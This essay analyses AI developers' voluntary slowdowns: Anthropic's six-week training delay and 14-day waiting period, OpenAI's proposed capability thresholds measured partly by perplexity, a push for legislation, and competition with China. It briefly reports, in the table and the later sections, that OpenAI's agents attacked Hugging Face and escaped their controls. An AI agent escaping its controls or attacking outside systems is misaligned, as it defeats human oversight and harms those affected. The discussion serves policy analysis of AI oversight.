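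The six-week pause was nearly as long as the median model has led Epoch AI's index. Anthropic may have lost less than six weeks, because its smaller research projects continued and will make up some of the time (UA.News, *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence*, 2026).

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the new run begin. Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, wonders whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another commenter replies that an employee would probably expose a fake pause.

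Better evidence comes from the prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October for its share sale. In it, Anthropic said it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month" to protect its weights. It also warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress compared with competitors and reduce its revenue. Because false statements in a prospectus carry legal penalties, even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic delayed something. METR might also be able to confirm whether a large training run has started, though it does not seem to have published anything on this.

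The prospectus also shows that Anthropic decided on the delay before 26 October, so OpenAI's statements in November cannot have caused it. OpenAI's September pause could have influenced it, if only because Anthropic would lose less ground by stopping after a main rival had already halted once. RogerDearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, estimates that safety problems had slowed OpenAI by about as much as the delay slowed Anthropic. No document shows that Anthropic took this into account.

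The delay was public five weeks before Amodei's essay, but no competitor appears to have announced a matching one in that time. This suggests that the disclosure alone did not prompt them to follow, although one sentence among the risk factors puts much less public pressure on a company than an essay by its chief executive.

The share sale and attacks from former allies gave Anthropic reasons to publicise its caution. The company had just raised about $81 billion. Nolan describes safety researchers leaving, more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters and a coalition's statement that Anthropic was not a safe developer. Announcing restraint might help with both investors and critics, whether or not it affected any rival.

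Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day it announced the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise doesn't show that investors rewarded the delay, because index funds had to buy the shares that day as MSCI added them to its global indexes, and rumours of a breakthrough in breaking encryption had circulated over the weekend. Still, the fear that a newly listed company's share price will collapse if it slows down looks less justified than it did in October.

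### What a 14-day wait does

Anthropic also introduced an experimental waiting period. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research to make future models more capable. Work on safety, alignment and security is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend.

The effect depends on how much the new model would have helped. During the wait, researchers can go on using the previous model. If research goes s times as fast with the new model, a wait of w days costs them

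w × (1 − 1/s) days.

If the new model would make research 20% faster (s = 1.2), a 14-day wait sets research back 2.3 days and a 90-day wait sets it back 15. If the model would double the speed, the same waits set research back 7 and 45 days. The rule slows research only slightly when models help a little, and slows it more as self-improvement speeds up. This fits Amodei's comparison with the control rods that keep a nuclear reactor from running out of control. The wait also gives people time to study a model before it helps build its successor.

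But Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety research. Many techniques make a model both safer and more useful to a research team, for example by improving how well it follows instructions. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside the company has said they are checking the 14 days.

### Who followed

The table sorts the main steps since Amodei's September essay, including Anthropic's own. "Verifiable" means an outsider has confirmed the step or is able to.

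| Developer and step | Kind of response | The developer's own reasons | Evidence that a rival influenced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI backs pacing and promises embedded evaluators, September | Endorsed in words | Its agents had attacked Hugging Face | Strong: Altman named Amodei and adopted his measure |
| OpenAI pauses training and shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Costly delay | An agent escaped its controls, and the new model failed internal tests | Weak: it had already paused in August |
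| Anthropic admits METR, October | Verifiable step | It was keeping its own promise | Weak: no rival had done this first |
| Anthropic delays pretraining, before 26 October | Costly delay | Intrusions disclosed in July, fear of theft and criticism from former allies | Unclear: OpenAI's pause may have made it cheaper |
| OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence, 30 November | Endorsed in words | Pachocki and Altman had already made similar arguments | Moderate for the date, weak for the idea |
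| xAI's Musk supports Amodei, September | Endorsed in words | None known | Strong, but only for the statement |
| Meta rejects an industry-wide slowdown, September | Not matched | It had disclosed an intrusion and delayed a model | None |
| Google releases Gemini 4 models, October and November | Not matched | It had disclosed intrusions in September | None |

OpenAI's statements closely followed Anthropic's, but its costly delays came after its own accidents. By early December, no rival appeared to have matched Anthropic's verifiable step.

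Google and Meta had accidents too, so if an intrusion were enough to make a company stop, they should also have paused training. Meta's Zuckerberg could point to a delayed launch, but Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). OpenAI's accident was larger, involving hundreds of agents, and its agents got past their controls again in September. A company's decision to pause may depend more on the size of its accident than on having had one.

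Google must have trained at least some of these models before the September appeal, and a company cannot be expected to abandon every finished product, so the releases do not show that Google disregarded the appeal when it planned them. But its staff had noticed the danger Amodei was describing. Logan Kilpatrick of Google said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement.

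OpenAI's statement of 30 November added no new delay or waiting period. OpenAI said its September pause had a "real competitive cost" and that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals followed comparable standards. As in the stopping models, a developer that cannot see what its rivals are doing has less reason to keep holding back.

### A shared measure of capability

To address that problem, OpenAI proposes thresholds for the whole industry. A developer would have to show adequate safeguards before building a model beyond each threshold. Pachocki had already argued in September that AI companies could not address the risks alone and called for common safety standards, according to Outlook Business. His November essay had also called for shared limits.

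Under the proposal, the first test would be whether people can monitor what a model is doing. The proposal would also cap how far AI could surpass human intelligence, and the cap could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. In the post accompanying the essay, reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, Altman called this a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot.

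OpenAI suggests measuring capability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model reads text in pieces called tokens and gives a probability to each one before seeing it. If N is the number of tokens and L is the sum of −ln p over them, where p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, then

perplexity = e^(L/N).

A perplexity of 8 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Lower is better.

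Developers cannot directly compare these numbers with each other's, a weakness Pachocki has acknowledged. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, so that L is 500 for both, but one divides the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 200. Their perplexities would be e^2 (about 7.4) and e^2.5 (about 12.2). Dividing L by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this difference, but the developers would also need to use the same text and keep it out of their training data.

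Reinforcement learning poses a harder problem because it can make a model much better at tasks without improving its predictions of text. OpenAI's August pause covered this kind of training. A limit based on perplexity alone would push developers towards the methods whose gains perplexity measures worst, which is presumably why OpenAI wants to use perplexity alongside other evaluations.

OpenAI plans to publish its progress on perplexity despite the commercial sensitivity, and this could become a verifiable step that others can copy. But the proposal has no numerical thresholds or timetable and does not specify who would enforce the limits.

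### Asking for a law

Amodei wants Congress to do the enforcing. His second essay proposes risk assessments that also cover models used only inside a company, mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed organisations, embedded evaluators, the waiting period, and a way to slow frontier development. To slow development, he prefers to block the training or deployment of models that pass a capability threshold without matching safeguards, according to UA.News. The alternative would be to cap the computing power developers use to make models more capable.

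A law would deal with several of the obstacles to voluntary restraint. Developers would not need an agreement that might break antitrust law, inspectors could check that a pause was real, and a company such as Google would have to comply even if it disagreed with Amodei. The first developer to slow down would no longer fall behind its domestic rivals.

Critics suspect that this would serve Anthropic's own interests. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argued that the largest developers would write rules only they could afford to follow. The proposed law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so it would spare most small firms. But a newcomer approaching the frontier would face the same costs as Anthropic with much less money. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts the accusation because companies usually capture regulators slowly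 and out of public view, while this argument is happening in public.

Critics have a better argument in the leaked draft of a bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress, which Politico reported on in October. According to Tech Trenches, the draft would let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. It would also have overridden some state rules. After criticism, Anthropic said it would revise that part, and Amodei wrote in a November essay that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas. Mowshowitz, who thinks Anthropic's standards are too low, agrees with Amodei on this and on keeping companies liable for the harm they cause.

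### Developers in China

A US law would not bind Chinese developers, and none of them appears to have matched the delays. Amodei rejects a full pause partly because he does not want an authoritarian state to build powerful AI first.

He estimates that the US lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. A six-week delay would use up about 23% of a six-month lead, 12% of a 12-month lead, and 35% of the four-month lag that Epoch AI measured for open-weight models. One such delay would leave most of the lead intact on any of these estimates, but three or four in a year might not.

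His first reply is that the United States can slow China in other ways, mainly by restricting exports of advanced chips. Mowshowitz agrees and thinks the US lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. His second reply is diplomacy. In September the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed, though neither country has promised to slow down.

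The lead also depends on how well US developers protect their models. A competitor that stole a frontier model's weights would catch up with that model immediately. Anthropic's prospectus gives protection against theft as the reason for the delay, so some of those six weeks may help preserve the lead, even though the delay also puts it at risk.
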